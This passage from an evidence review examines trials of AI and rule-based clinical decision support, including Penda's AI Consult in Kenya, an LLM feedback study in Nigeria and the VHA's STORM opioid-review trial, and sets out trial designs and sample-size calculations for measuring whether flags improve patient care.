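| Unsafe or inappropriate, at least somewhat (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Officers wrongly followed unsafe advice, in full or in part, in 25 cases. They wrongly ignored sound advice in 206 cases and followed only part of it in another 532. Of the 716 decisions the panel judged unjustified, only 15 involved following the advice in full.

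Even so, the officers often failed to spot unsafe advice. They followed at least part of it in 25 of 42 cases (60%), compared with 712 of 918 (78%) for sound advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate for a version that Penda used in 2024, which gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. In 1,469 visits, that version made 115 potentially harmful recommendations, and officers adopted at least part of 67 of them (58%). Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. In 118 visits, the advice reduced a risk in the officer's original plan.

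The red alerts give a rough estimate of the value of the officers' review. Officers ignored 17 unsafe recommendations and 206 sound ones, or about 12 sound ones for each unsafe one. Patients would have done better if officers had followed every recommendation, unless following an unsafe one is at least 12 times as bad as ignoring a sound one.

This estimate is probably too hard on the officers. The panel worked from records, which may not show that a drug was out of stock, that the patient couldn't afford a test, or that she had refused it. The panel also seems to have judged decisions mainly by the quality of the advice, since it approved 180 of the 195 decisions to follow it fully but only 18 of the 232 decisions not to. The trial itself can't show whether stricter or looser review would have been better, because every officer with AI Consult was equally free to ignore it. (A trial of opioid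 patients in the US veterans' health system varied the review itself.)

### Fewer errors in the records

An earlier study at 15 of the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), had much more favourable results. It compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly split into groups with and without AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. From March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

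Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinician did not. This difference could be due to chance, and Penda had reports from only about 40% of patients.

The two Penda studies conflict less than they seem to, because most patients in primary care recover even if their treatment is imperfect. If treatment failures fell in the same proportion as treatment errors, a 13% reduction would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%, and a trial designed to detect a fall to 1% would probably miss it. But when reviewers rated the records of 2,000 sampled visits from the trial, the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with AI Consult.

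Better notes may also make the improvement in care look larger than it was. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the 2025 study their notes had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A reviewer who sees only the notes can't tell whether a clinician forgot to ask a question or forgot to write down the answer. OpenAI also funded the study, chose the raters and employed several of the authors.

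The two studies also differed in coaching. In the first month of the 2025 study, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red rating, and the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians with the tool than for those whose red ratings were hidden. The reduction in treatment errors that month was only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then sent each clinician with the tool their own rate and their rank among colleagues, and arranged coaching by enthusiastic peers. The rate of unresolved red ratings fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice. It also began four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in its control group may already have learned from the tool.

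Korom and colleagues also provide rare evidence about errors the tool fails to flag. Their raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was red and in 21% where it was green. For treatment, the figures were 68% and 34%. The ratings are informative, but a clinician who stops checking when she sees green would miss many errors. These rates are uncertain because two doctors who rated the same visit agreed about errors only modestly more often than expected by chance.

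Two patients in the study died in cases that staff reported as safety concerns. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. The software silently recorded several red alerts, which the clinician could not see. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The software recommended oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether anyone saw the alert. Penda's reviewers thought that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

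Outcomes that depend on patients' satisfaction can make bad care look better than good care. In the same study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. A patient who expects antibiotics for a cold may go to another clinic if the first one correctly refuses to prescribe them. Counting such visits as failures in a trial would make a tool that reduced over-treatment look worse.

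### Doctors who saw the same patients

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether reviews of records overstate the benefit. They studied 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A clinic doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Nobody treated patients according to the health workers' plans, so the study measured the quality of decisions rather than patient outcomes.

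Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the feedback, and in 95% of cases they said it helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans omitted needed drugs slightly less often, but included more tests that the doctors considered useless.

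For 59 of the patients, academic doctors also compared the plans using only the written records. They judged that the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had examined the same patients found a reduction of only four points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended treatment. The academic doctors may have been right to give more weight to the long-term benefit of treatment, or the clinic doctors may have known that these patients were unlikely to continue it.

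Laboratory results support the less favourable view. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not a health worker had ordered them. The feedback led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but order more anaemia and urinary tests, nearly all of which were negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they found.

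The health workers also did little to filter the advice. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Health workers adopted 37% of the changes that would have brought their plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. These rates are close to the equal rates expected from a reviewer who overrides flags at random. However, the comparison treats the doctor's plan as correct, and another language model, GPT-5, classified the changes as moving closer to or further from that plan.

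### Flags that may have saved lives

Randomised trials have found that a few flags benefit patients. Taj and colleagues describe two such trials in sepsis. Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 patients with sepsis at an American emergency department to usual care or to a flag in the record that also sent a message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours with usual care. Over the next 28 days, patients with the flag spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. The pharmacist may have been responsible for much of the improvement, since the trial did not test the flag without the message.

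In Thailand, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues compared a machine-learning flag on a shared screen with a conventional rule-based alert in 574 patients with sepsis. With the new flag, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% with the old one. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter with the new flag, at 46 minutes instead of 50. Taj and colleagues report no patient outcomes for this trial. Like the TREWS comparison, both trials left out patients without sepsis, so they can't measure over-treatment.

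Older pooled analyses estimated that sepsis alerts reduced deaths by more. A 2022 meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, put the reduction at 29%, but only six of its 36 studies were randomised, and the calculation used the results of the other 30 as its starting point. Another, from 2024, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found 19% fewer deaths with alerts. Hospitals often introduce such alerts along with staff training and new treatment rules, so a comparison with earlier years would measure the combined effect of all three.

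The best evidence that a flag can prevent deaths comes from a Taiwanese trial by Lin and colleagues, which Taj and colleagues rate at low risk of bias. The trial used software that estimated a patient's risk of dying based on an electrocardiogram (ECG). It randomly assigned 15,965 patients to usual care or to a system that sent the result to the patient's doctor, with a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group and 4.3% in the usual-care group died. If the warnings caused the whole difference, they prevented about one death for every 140 patients in the warning group.

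The benefit was concentrated among patients with a high-risk ECG, whose risk of death at any given time was 31% lower with the warnings (confidence interval 10% to 47%). This subgroup result is more convincing than the one from the Yale hospitals because the researchers had planned the analysis in advance and these were the patients whose doctors received a warning. The software may also have given doctors information they couldn't see for themselves, whereas the kidney alert repeated a laboratory result already in the chart.

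But finding more disease with an ECG does not always save lives. Tsai and colleagues tested a flag for a weak heartbeat in another Taiwanese trial, with 13,631 hospital patients. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of patients with the flag and 1.1% without it, but deaths within 30 days hardly differed (4.3% and 4.5%). Taj and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias, partly because the researchers changed the main outcome during the study.

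### What the systematic reviews found

These are only a few of the trials, but reviews from 2026 suggest that the wider pattern is similar. Taj and colleagues reviewed six randomised trials and report patient outcomes for only three of them, those by Tarabichi, Lin and Tsai.

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. In eight, at least one process outcome improved, such as how closely staff followed a protocol. Two reported fewer deaths, one with a model that predicted sepsis and one with a machine-learning early-warning system. Most found no consistent effect on patients.

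Cardiology has more evidence, and it is somewhat more encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Johnson and Leeson, August 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI with nearly 1.7 million patients. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, which was usually a process outcome. When the reviewers pooled trials of decision support based on medical images, they found 26% fewer major cardiovascular events than with routine care (confidence interval 4% to 42%). They rated the certainty of evidence as low or very low for every outcome, and only seven trials had a low risk of bias. About two thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year, which is too short to judge most preventive treatment.

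Primary care, where doctors prescribe most statins, has the least evidence. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found 11 studies, all from high-income countries and only four of them experiments. Five of the 11 measured patient outcomes, and the effects were limited or inconsistent. Only two evaluated safety, and they looked at technical faults or patient-reported side effects, which would not reveal that a patient had taken a drug for years without needing it.

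## A trial that randomised the review itself: opioid patients in the US veterans' health system

In the trials so far, researchers switched a flag or an AI tool on or off and let clinicians review its output as they liked. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US military veterans, instead varied which patients a team of clinicians had to review. The patients were taking opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdose.

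### The score and the team

The Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) is a dashboard built on a statistical model. The model uses diagnoses, prescriptions, past overdoses and emergency visits to estimate each patient's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. The dashboard shows clinicians this risk as a percentage and as a category from low to very high, along with the patient's risk factors, the protective measures already in place and any upcoming appointments (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, 2019). The model identifies high-risk patients fairly well. The 8.8% of patients with the highest scores account for 50.2% of the events, which makes their risk 5.7 times the average, according to *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation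 (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

In March 2018, the VHA ordered its medical centres to review every patient flagged as "very high" risk. The review team must include someone from the addiction programme or a mental health clinician, and can call on pain specialists, pharmacists and others. In Orlando, clinical pharmacists lead the reviews, according to Hundley, Nguyen and colleagues (2024). The team checks the patient's risk and prescriptions and decides whether to add safeguards, such as a naloxone kit to reverse an overdose or a referral to a pain specialist.

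This review involves far more than a doctor does in clearing a pop-up in seven seconds. Reviewers also don't choose whether to accept or override a recommendation, so the trial has no acceptance rates to compare with those from the experiments.

### The stepped-wedge design

In a stepped-wedge trial, every group starts without the intervention and ends with it, and researchers randomise when each group switches. Here the groups were all 140 VHA medical centres, and the intervention was a lower threshold for the "very high" label.

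| | April 2018 to February 2019 | February to August 2019 | From August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 70 centres | Review the top 1% | Review the top 5% | Review the top 5% |
| Other 70 centres | Review the top 1% | Review the top 1% | Review the top 5% |

The top 1% had a predicted risk above 16.56%, and the top 5% above 6.09%. The trial covered patients between the two thresholds. A veteran with a risk of 10% needed a review only after his centre switched to the lower threshold, although his score was the same. The VHA changed the threshold without telling the centres.

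The middle column contains the cleanest comparison, because a randomly assigned half of the centres had the wider mandate while the other half did not. The rest of the data compares earlier patients with later ones. Opioid prescribing and overdose prevention were changing throughout the VHA in these years, so researchers have to adjust for the month as well as for lasting differences between centres.

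### Fewer deaths, but only after adjustment

Strombotne, Legler and colleagues (2022) followed 44,042 patients for up to 127 days in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*.

| | Without the mandate (32,197 patients) | With the mandate (11,845 patients) | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team review completed | 4.2% | 29.8% | Odds ratio 5.1 (3.6 to 7.2) |
| Average number of protective measures | 2.65 | 2.99 | 0.5 more (0.39 to 0.61) |
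| Any serious adverse event | About 12% | About 12% | Odds ratio 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | Odds ratio 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |

The adjusted odds of death were 22% lower with the mandate, but the unadjusted death rates were almost the same. As in the Kenyan trial, the two groups may have contained different mixes of patients. Patients under the mandate all joined in 2019. If later patients were more likely to die whatever their centre did, the mandate could have reduced deaths without lowering the unadjusted rate.

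Something like this may well have happened. Many of the patients without the mandate were on the list from the trial's first day, whereas those who joined later had probably just become high-risk, some because of a new illness. Metastatic cancer was slightly more common among patients with the mandate (7.0% compared with 6.1%). Strombotne and colleagues stopped following patients without the mandate when their centre switched to it, so there was less time to record deaths in that group.

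So the adjustment is reasonable, but the finding depends on it. Only six months of the trial had centres in both conditions. For the other months, the statistical model has to separate the effect of the mandate from changes over time. The estimates had the same direction when the researchers left out some of the months.

The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy* (2017), named serious adverse events as the main outcome and did not list deaths. Strombotne and colleagues added deaths after the trial had started and call that outcome exploratory. Their reason was sound, since VHA records include every death but include an overdose or a fall only if the patient comes to the VHA for care. Still, death was the only one of 11 adverse outcomes with a significant adjusted effect. If the mandate had affected none of the 11, the probability of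 at least one result this strong would be up to about 8%.

### Could the reviews have saved that many lives?

If 6.7% of patients die without the mandate, an odds ratio of 0.78 means about 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The mandate produced about 256 extra reviews per 1,000 patients. If those reviews caused the whole fall in deaths, one in 19 prevented a death within four months, and being reviewed cut a patient's risk of death by about 80%.

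That is very hard to believe of any meeting about a patient's prescriptions. It is even harder to believe given the adjusted odds ratio for reviews, which implies only about 140 extra reviews per 1,000 patients. Those reviews could have prevented 14 deaths only if they went to people whose risk of death was well above average.

The true effect may be smaller than the estimate. At the cautious end of the confidence interval, the mandate prevents about four deaths per 1,000, and a review would need to cut the risk of death by about a quarter, which is still a large effect but less implausible. The label may also have helped patients who never had a formal review. A doctor who saw "very high" next to a name might have phoned the patient or changed a prescription without convening the team.

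The increase in protective measures doesn't settle the question, because only some of them could plausibly save a life on their own. Patients under the mandate received an average of half a measure more each. The measures ranged from addiction treatment and naloxone to signed consent forms and checks of a prescription database.

The adverse-event results are also puzzling. STORM predicts overdoses and suicide-related events, so a successful review should prevent those first. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.18 for opioid overdoses (0.81 to 1.73) and 0.59 for suicide-related events (0.33 to 1.05), both compatible with no effect. Without the mandate, patients had at most 26 recorded overdoses and suicide-related events per 1,000, and many of these were presumably not fatal, so it is hard to attribute 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 to preventing them.

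Strombotne and colleagues suggest that patients with a review saw VHA doctors more often, so more of their adverse events were recorded, which hid a real reduction. That could be right, and a fatal overdose at home may never reach the medical record. But about 19% of these patients also had heart failure and 34% had chronic lung disease, so closer follow-up might have prevented some deaths that had little to do with overdose. The paper doesn't give causes of death, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

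### Patients with a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder

A secondary analysis of the same trial suggests the opposite. It covered 28,251 patients diagnosed with opioid use disorder (addiction or other harmful use) during the trial. According to Rastegar's summary, *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, 1.4% of them died within 90 days, and the adjusted odds of death were 1.7 times as high at centres with the wider mandate (confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87). That is roughly one extra death per 100 patients. Serious adverse events did not change significantly.

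Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none afterwards, the odds of death were 5.9 times as high (1.85 to 18.6). Rastegar suggests that doctors may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly. A review could plausibly lead to this if the team notices signs of addiction, a doctor ends the prescription, and the patient goes into withdrawal or buys something more dangerous.

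Both results can be true, because a policy can help most high-risk patients and harm a minority. But the secondary analysis has weaknesses. It grouped patients by whether their centre had switched, so it included people whose own scores never required a review. The mandate may also have changed who got the diagnosis, because teams that look for addiction find more of it. The two groups would then contain different kinds of patients.

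The 5.9 figure needs particular caution because of immortal time bias, as in the Korean study of cardiac arrests. Someone who dies a week after diagnosis has had little time to collect another prescription, so they tend to be counted as having "stopped". This happens with and without the mandate, but grouping patients by what happened after diagnosis loses much of the benefit of randomisation. The confidence interval is also very wide.

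Evidence from outside the trial suggests that withdrawing opioids raises the risk of harm, though probably not sixfold. The CDC (2022) guideline on opioids for pain links stopping long-term, high-dose treatment to mental health crises, overdoses and overdose deaths, but also cites a study in which lasting discontinuation was associated with about half the overdose risk. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* analysed more than 400,000 episodes of stable treatment among commercially insured patients without signs of misuse. Tapering raised the risk of overdose or suicide events by only 0.15 percentage points over 11 months. The paper cites an earlier study of veterans in which the rate of overdose or suicide was 1.7 to 6.8 times as high after stopping.

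Doctors often stop opioids because a patient is already in trouble, which inflates estimates of the harm caused by stopping. Stanford's *What Happens When Patients Lose Their Long-Term Opioid Treatment?* describes a study led by Adrienne Sabety that largely avoids this problem, because the patients lost their prescriptions when their prescriber left the workforce. Suicide attempts and hospital admissions rose for several months, but overdoses and deaths did not change significantly.

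The main trial doesn't show how often reviews ended a prescription that a patient needed. Strombotne and colleagues name changes in prescribing as a possible mechanism, but their outcomes did not include opioid doses or pain. A veteran who was under-treated because he lost effective pain relief would appear in the results only if he died or had a recorded adverse event.

### Threatening the centres

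The VHA also randomised whether centres faced consequences for completing too few reviews. It ordered all the centres to carry out the reviews, but warned only half of them that any centre completing fewer than 97% of those required within six months would have to write an action plan and accept outside coaching and oversight.

*Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool* (Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) found no relationship between the threat and adverse events or deaths. Patients at centres without the threat were more likely to get a review. *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* (Rogal, Chinman and colleagues, 2020) found no difference in review completion between the two notices, but it had data from only 89 centres over three months. Centres that ran training at the start, or regularly shared what they had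 learned, completed more reviews.

In those three months, when the mandate covered only the top 1%, the typical centre in Rogal's survey completed 71% of its reviews. The later completion rate for patients between the two thresholds was 29.8%. The two percentages were calculated differently, but workload probably explains part of the gap, since Strombotne and colleagues report that the longer list strained clinicians at many centres.

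A longer list may also have led to later or more hurried reviews for the patients at highest risk, if teams had to cover the top 5% with the staff they had for the top 1%. The analysis excluded these patients because their label never changed, so the odds ratio of 0.78 would not reflect any harm to them.

### The same score, different risks

STORM does not use race as an input, but the same score does not mean the same risk for every group. The Incidental Economist's *VHA's Risk Prediction Model* describes a 2023 study of 84,473 veterans with scores just below the top 5%. The researchers chose this range because reviews could have changed outcomes for patients in the top 5%. Over six months, Black veterans had a lower rate of recorded adverse events than white veterans with similar scores, and Black, Hispanic and Asian veterans had lower death rates.

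Age explained some of the difference in deaths. Among veterans under 65, only Hispanic patients had significantly lower odds of death than white patients. White veterans also get care outside the VHA more often, so some of their overdoses would be missing from VHA data, and the true gap in adverse events could be wider than measured.

List, Palevsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* that the VHA also found different error rates by race and ethnicity in its own check of 4.2 million patients' records from 2014. The VHA has considered separate models or thresholds for different groups.

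With a single threshold, Black veterans probably get the "very high" label at a lower true risk than white veterans do. If the team responds with naloxone and an earlier appointment, they get a little more attention than their risk calls for, but if it takes away their painkillers, they bear more of the harm from wrong flags.

### Separating the score from the review

Every centre had the dashboard and an order to set up review teams from the start, so neither can by itself explain the difference in deaths. For patients between the thresholds, the trial changed the label and the duty to review them. It can't separate the effects of these two changes, and it can't show whether STORM chose the right patients, because every group used STORM to choose them.

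To measure the value of the score, the VHA would have needed another group of centres whose teams reviewed as many patients but chose them without STORM, for example by opioid dose and past overdoses. Researchers would then have counted deaths and overdoses among all opioid patients at each centre, because the two methods would have selected different people for review.

According to AHRQ, STORM identified nearly twice as many of the patients who later had an event as earlier methods did. Suppose 1,000 patients chosen by STORM would have 80 events without a review, and 1,000 chosen by the older method would have 40. If a review prevents a fifth of events in either group, it would prevent 16 at the STORM centres and eight at the others. If both sets of centres did equally well, the benefit would come from the review, and a hospital could get it without the model.

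A group whose doctors saw the "very high" label but had no duty to review the case would also show how much they do in response to the label alone.

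## What a trial must measure to show that flags improve care

The STORM trial could not separate the effect of the score from the effect of the review, and most trials of flags leave even more unmeasured. A flag benefits a patient only if the software is accurate in that hospital, the clinician sees the flag, the clinician's review distinguishes correct flags from incorrect ones, treatment changes, and the new treatment helps the patient.

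| What has to be true | Study that tests it | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| The software is accurate here | Comparison of its inputs and predictions with local patients, before clinicians see any flags | Researchers rely on accuracy measured elsewhere |
| The clinician sees the flag | Logs of what appeared on screen and when, plus a survey | Logs show that a message appeared, not that anyone read it |
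| Review separates right flags from wrong ones | Blinded judgement of accepted and overridden flags | Researchers report a single acceptance rate |
| Treatment changes | Randomised trial of visible and silent flags | Researchers count only patients who qualify for treatment |
| Patients do better | Trial that counts deaths, heart attacks or admissions, or earlier trials of the treatment itself | Too few patients, or too short a follow-up |

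Losses at successive stages can together remove most of the benefit. Suppose 1,000 people need a statin and don't take one, and the software flags 778 of them, the same share as in the earlier example. If doctors notice 90% of the flags and accept 90% of those, 630 patients are offered the drug. If 80% of them start it and half of those keep taking it, 252 people stay on it. At a ten-year risk of 10%, the statin prevents about six heart attacks and strokes among them, compared with 25 if all 1,000 had taken it. Researchers who counted only heart attacks and strokes could not tell whether the benefit was lost because of the software, the doctors or the patients. Wrong flags pass through the same stages, so reducing losses at a stage can also increase over-treatment.

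*Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of decision support built into health records, published up to April 2022. Only 29% of the trial reports described any testing or validation of the software. Among the trials of alerts, 15% measured alert fatigue, and none reported whether the alert appeared while the clinician was making the decision it concerned. The main outcome was purely a process outcome in 57% of the trials.

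Changes in care don't always lead to better survival. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. With alerts, doctors consulted kidney specialists more often, started dialysis more often and gave fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. The kidney injury was less likely to get worse, but patients were no less likely to die.

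### Whom to randomise

Researchers randomised patients in 24 of the 106 trials, clinicians in 27, and larger groups such as practices or hospitals in 55. Randomising patients usually takes the fewest participants, because the same doctors treat both groups. But a doctor who sees flags for some of her patients may learn to look for the same problem in the others. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes the flag look less effective than it is.

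How the software is installed sometimes determines whether a trial can randomise individual clinicians or must randomise whole sites. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* notes that hospitals usually launch decision support through an update to the whole record system. In a 2024 trial at 19 British general practices, *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System*, every clinician in a practice could use the tool once it was installed, so the researchers randomised practices. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues could switch their tool on for individual clinical officers. They judged the risk of contamination to be low because the officers worked alone in their consulting rooms, though colleagues presumably also talk between patients.

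Randomising clinicians or hospitals takes more participants because patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment. If a doctor prescribes statins to nearly everyone, her fortieth patient adds little information. The required number of patients rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per doctor, and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between doctors. With 40 patients per doctor and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs 2.95 times as many patients.

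Contamination also increases the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose a flag raises prescribing by 7.2 percentage points, but seeing it also leads doctors to prescribe more often to their unflagged patients, by 2 points. The measured difference falls to 5.2 points, and detecting it takes about 1.9 times as many patients. In this example, randomising patients would still require fewer of them than randomising doctors, but the estimate would be too low, and a larger trial would not correct it. Clustering makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Contamination is probably a small problem for a prompt that mainly reminds a doctor about the patient in front of her, and a larger one for a flag that teaches her something new.

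In a crossover trial, each clinician works one period with the flags and one without them. This design needs fewer clinicians, but *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for studies of AI in heart imaging, warns that what clinicians learn in one period can carry over into the next.

### Silent flags and a trial with four groups

Whichever way researchers randomise, the comparison group should have silent flags, which the software records but doesn't show to doctors. Without them, researchers have to find comparable patients another way, such as using those whom doctors diagnosed without help, and these patients may differ from the ones the software would have flagged. Silent flags also show how often doctors would treat flagged patients without seeing the flag.

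Hiding a flag from clinicians is easy to justify when nobody knows whether showing it helps, but harder if the software detects something dangerous, such as the low oxygen level of the infant who died in Penda's care. Researchers can decide in advance which findings are urgent enough for someone to phone the clinician, and count those calls as part of the trial.

A trial with four groups can separate the effect of the flag from that of the review:

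- Neither: flags are silent and doctors work as usual.
- Flag only: doctors see the flags but have no extra time for review and no duty to carry it out.
- Review only: flags are silent, and doctors have time set aside to review the same number of patients, chosen without the software.
- Both: doctors have the same time set aside, and use it to review flagged patients.

These invented results show how to read such a trial.

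| Group | New statins per 1,000 people who should have one | New statins per 1,000 people who should not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 10 |
| Flag only | 110 | 30 |
| Review only | 90 | 10 |
| Both | 170 | 15 |

Comparing "both" with "flag only" shows that organised review adds 60 right prescriptions and prevents 15 needless ones. Comparing "both" with "review only" shows that the software adds 80 right prescriptions and five needless ones. A trial with only the first and last groups would show a gain of 100 right prescriptions, but not how much of it came from the software and how much from the review. A hospital that then bought the software without paying for the doctors' time would gain only 40 right prescriptions, and would have 20 more needless ones instead of five.

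A trial with four groups needs many participants, though, because each comparison between two groups uses only half of them. Testing whether the combined effect of the flag and the review exceeds the sum of their separate effects takes four times as many people as testing an average effect of the same size.

### Judging accepted and overridden flags

To find out whether the reviewers were right, researchers need other clinicians to judge a sample of the same cases. These clinicians should not know which group the patient was in, whether the software raised a flag, or what the reviewer decided. Otherwise they may share the reviewer's automation bias. They can be blinded even when nobody else in the trial can be. *Less Is More*, the protocol for a trial of medication reviews in older hospital patients, assigns the judging of the main outcome to an independent blinded team.

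The sample has to include accepted flags as well as overrides, and the counts from each group have to be scaled up to the group's full size. The careful reviewer in the earlier example accepted 780 flags, of which 150 were wrong, and overrode 220, of which 150 were also wrong. If judges examine 100 flags from each group, they should find about 19 wrong flags among the accepted ones and 68 among the overridden ones. Scaling up gives about 148 wrong flags accepted and 150 overridden, which matches the true rate of 50%. Without scaling, she would appear to have accepted only 19 of 87 wrong flags, or 22%, because the judges examined nearly half of her overrides but only about an eighth of her acceptances.

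The sample should also include patients without flags, because omission errors occur only among them. These errors are rare. If 200 of 10,000 unflagged patients need treatment, a random sample of 100 would contain about two who do. Researchers can find more by sampling heavily from patients just below the threshold or with missing inputs, and scaling the results in the same way.

Judges who see only the notes may disagree with doctors who have examined the patient, as in the Nigerian study. Someone should therefore remeasure blood pressure in at least part of the sample and ask those patients about smoking, symptoms and preferences. Two judges should rate each case independently, because the raters of Penda's records often disagreed.

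A trial should separately measure treatment among people who should not receive it. Researchers can define this group before the trial starts, for example as everyone with a PREVENT risk below 3% and no other reason for a statin, plus everyone with a recorded reason to avoid one. They then count new prescriptions in that group under visible flags and under silent flags. This takes little work if the data come from the record system.

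### Detecting harm at one hospital

An average can hide harm, as the kidney-alert trial suggested when deaths rose at two of its six hospitals. Results can also differ between wards. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a later trial of kidney alerts, cites a 2015 trial in which more patients on surgical wards had dialysis with alerts than without. Researchers should list the hospitals and wards to compare before they see any results, and publish the figures for each one.

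Trials also need a rule for stopping early at a single site. A safety board that checks six hospitals four times makes 24 comparisons. If it paused the alerts at a hospital whenever excess deaths crossed a limit that chance alone would cross in 2.5% of checks, a harmless alert would cause an average of 0.6 pauses per trial. A stricter limit, which chance would cross in 0.1% of checks, would cause almost none. But the excess deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals in the kidney trial would have fallen just short of the stricter limit, even in the complete data.

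Two limits work better than one. Crossing the looser limit could pause the alerts at that site while the board reads the notes of the patients who died, and crossing the stricter one could end the trial there. In the kidney trial, the two hospitals would have crossed the looser limit about halfway through if their death rates had been the same then as at the end. However, this assumes a plan to look at those two hospitals together, and nobody had made one beforehand.

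This matters more when patients don't know they are in a trial. In 50 of the 106 trials that Chen, Wilson and colleagues reviewed, an ethics board had waived consent, usually a sign that it expected little risk.

### How many people a trial of heart attacks would need

Nudging both doctors and patients raised statin prescribing by 7.2 percentage points in the Pennsylvania text-message trial. Suppose researchers wanted to show that this prevents heart attacks and strokes among people with a five-year risk of 5%, and that statins prevent a quarter of these events. The expected difference between the groups is:

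0.072 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points

The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the risk of an event and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (its power). If p is 0.05 and d is 0.0009, n is about 920,000 per group, so the trial would need to follow 1.84 million people for five years.

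| Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|
| As above | 920,000 |
| Five-year risk of 10% instead of 5% | 440,000 |
| Statins prevent 35% of events instead of 25% | 470,000 |
| Prescribing rises by 15 points instead of 7.2 | 210,000 |
| All three of these improvements | 51,000 |
| Half of the extra patients never take the tablets | 3,700,000 |
| Everyone in one group takes a statin and nobody in the other does | 4,800 |

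The last row is roughly a placebo-controlled trial of the drug. A trial of the prompt needs 193 times as many people because the prompt changes treatment for only 7.2% of them, and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of that share (1 ÷ 0.072² = 193).

None of these figures allows for clustering. If researchers randomised practices with 500 eligible patients each, and ρ were only 0.001, the design effect would be about 1.5, and the trial would need about 1.4 million patients in each group, from about 2,800 practices. Recruiting more patients at each practice soon adds little precision. With 100 practices and the same ρ, the trial's estimate could never be more precise than one from 100,000 unrelated patients, however many patients it enrolled.

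Other outcomes need far fewer people, again before allowing for clustering.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| New statin prescriptions | 7.3% to 14.5% | 290 |
| LDL cholesterol | 2.9 mg/dL | 2,300 |
| Prescriptions to people who should not have one | 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| Worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death in hospital | 20.9% to 16.7% | 1,400 |

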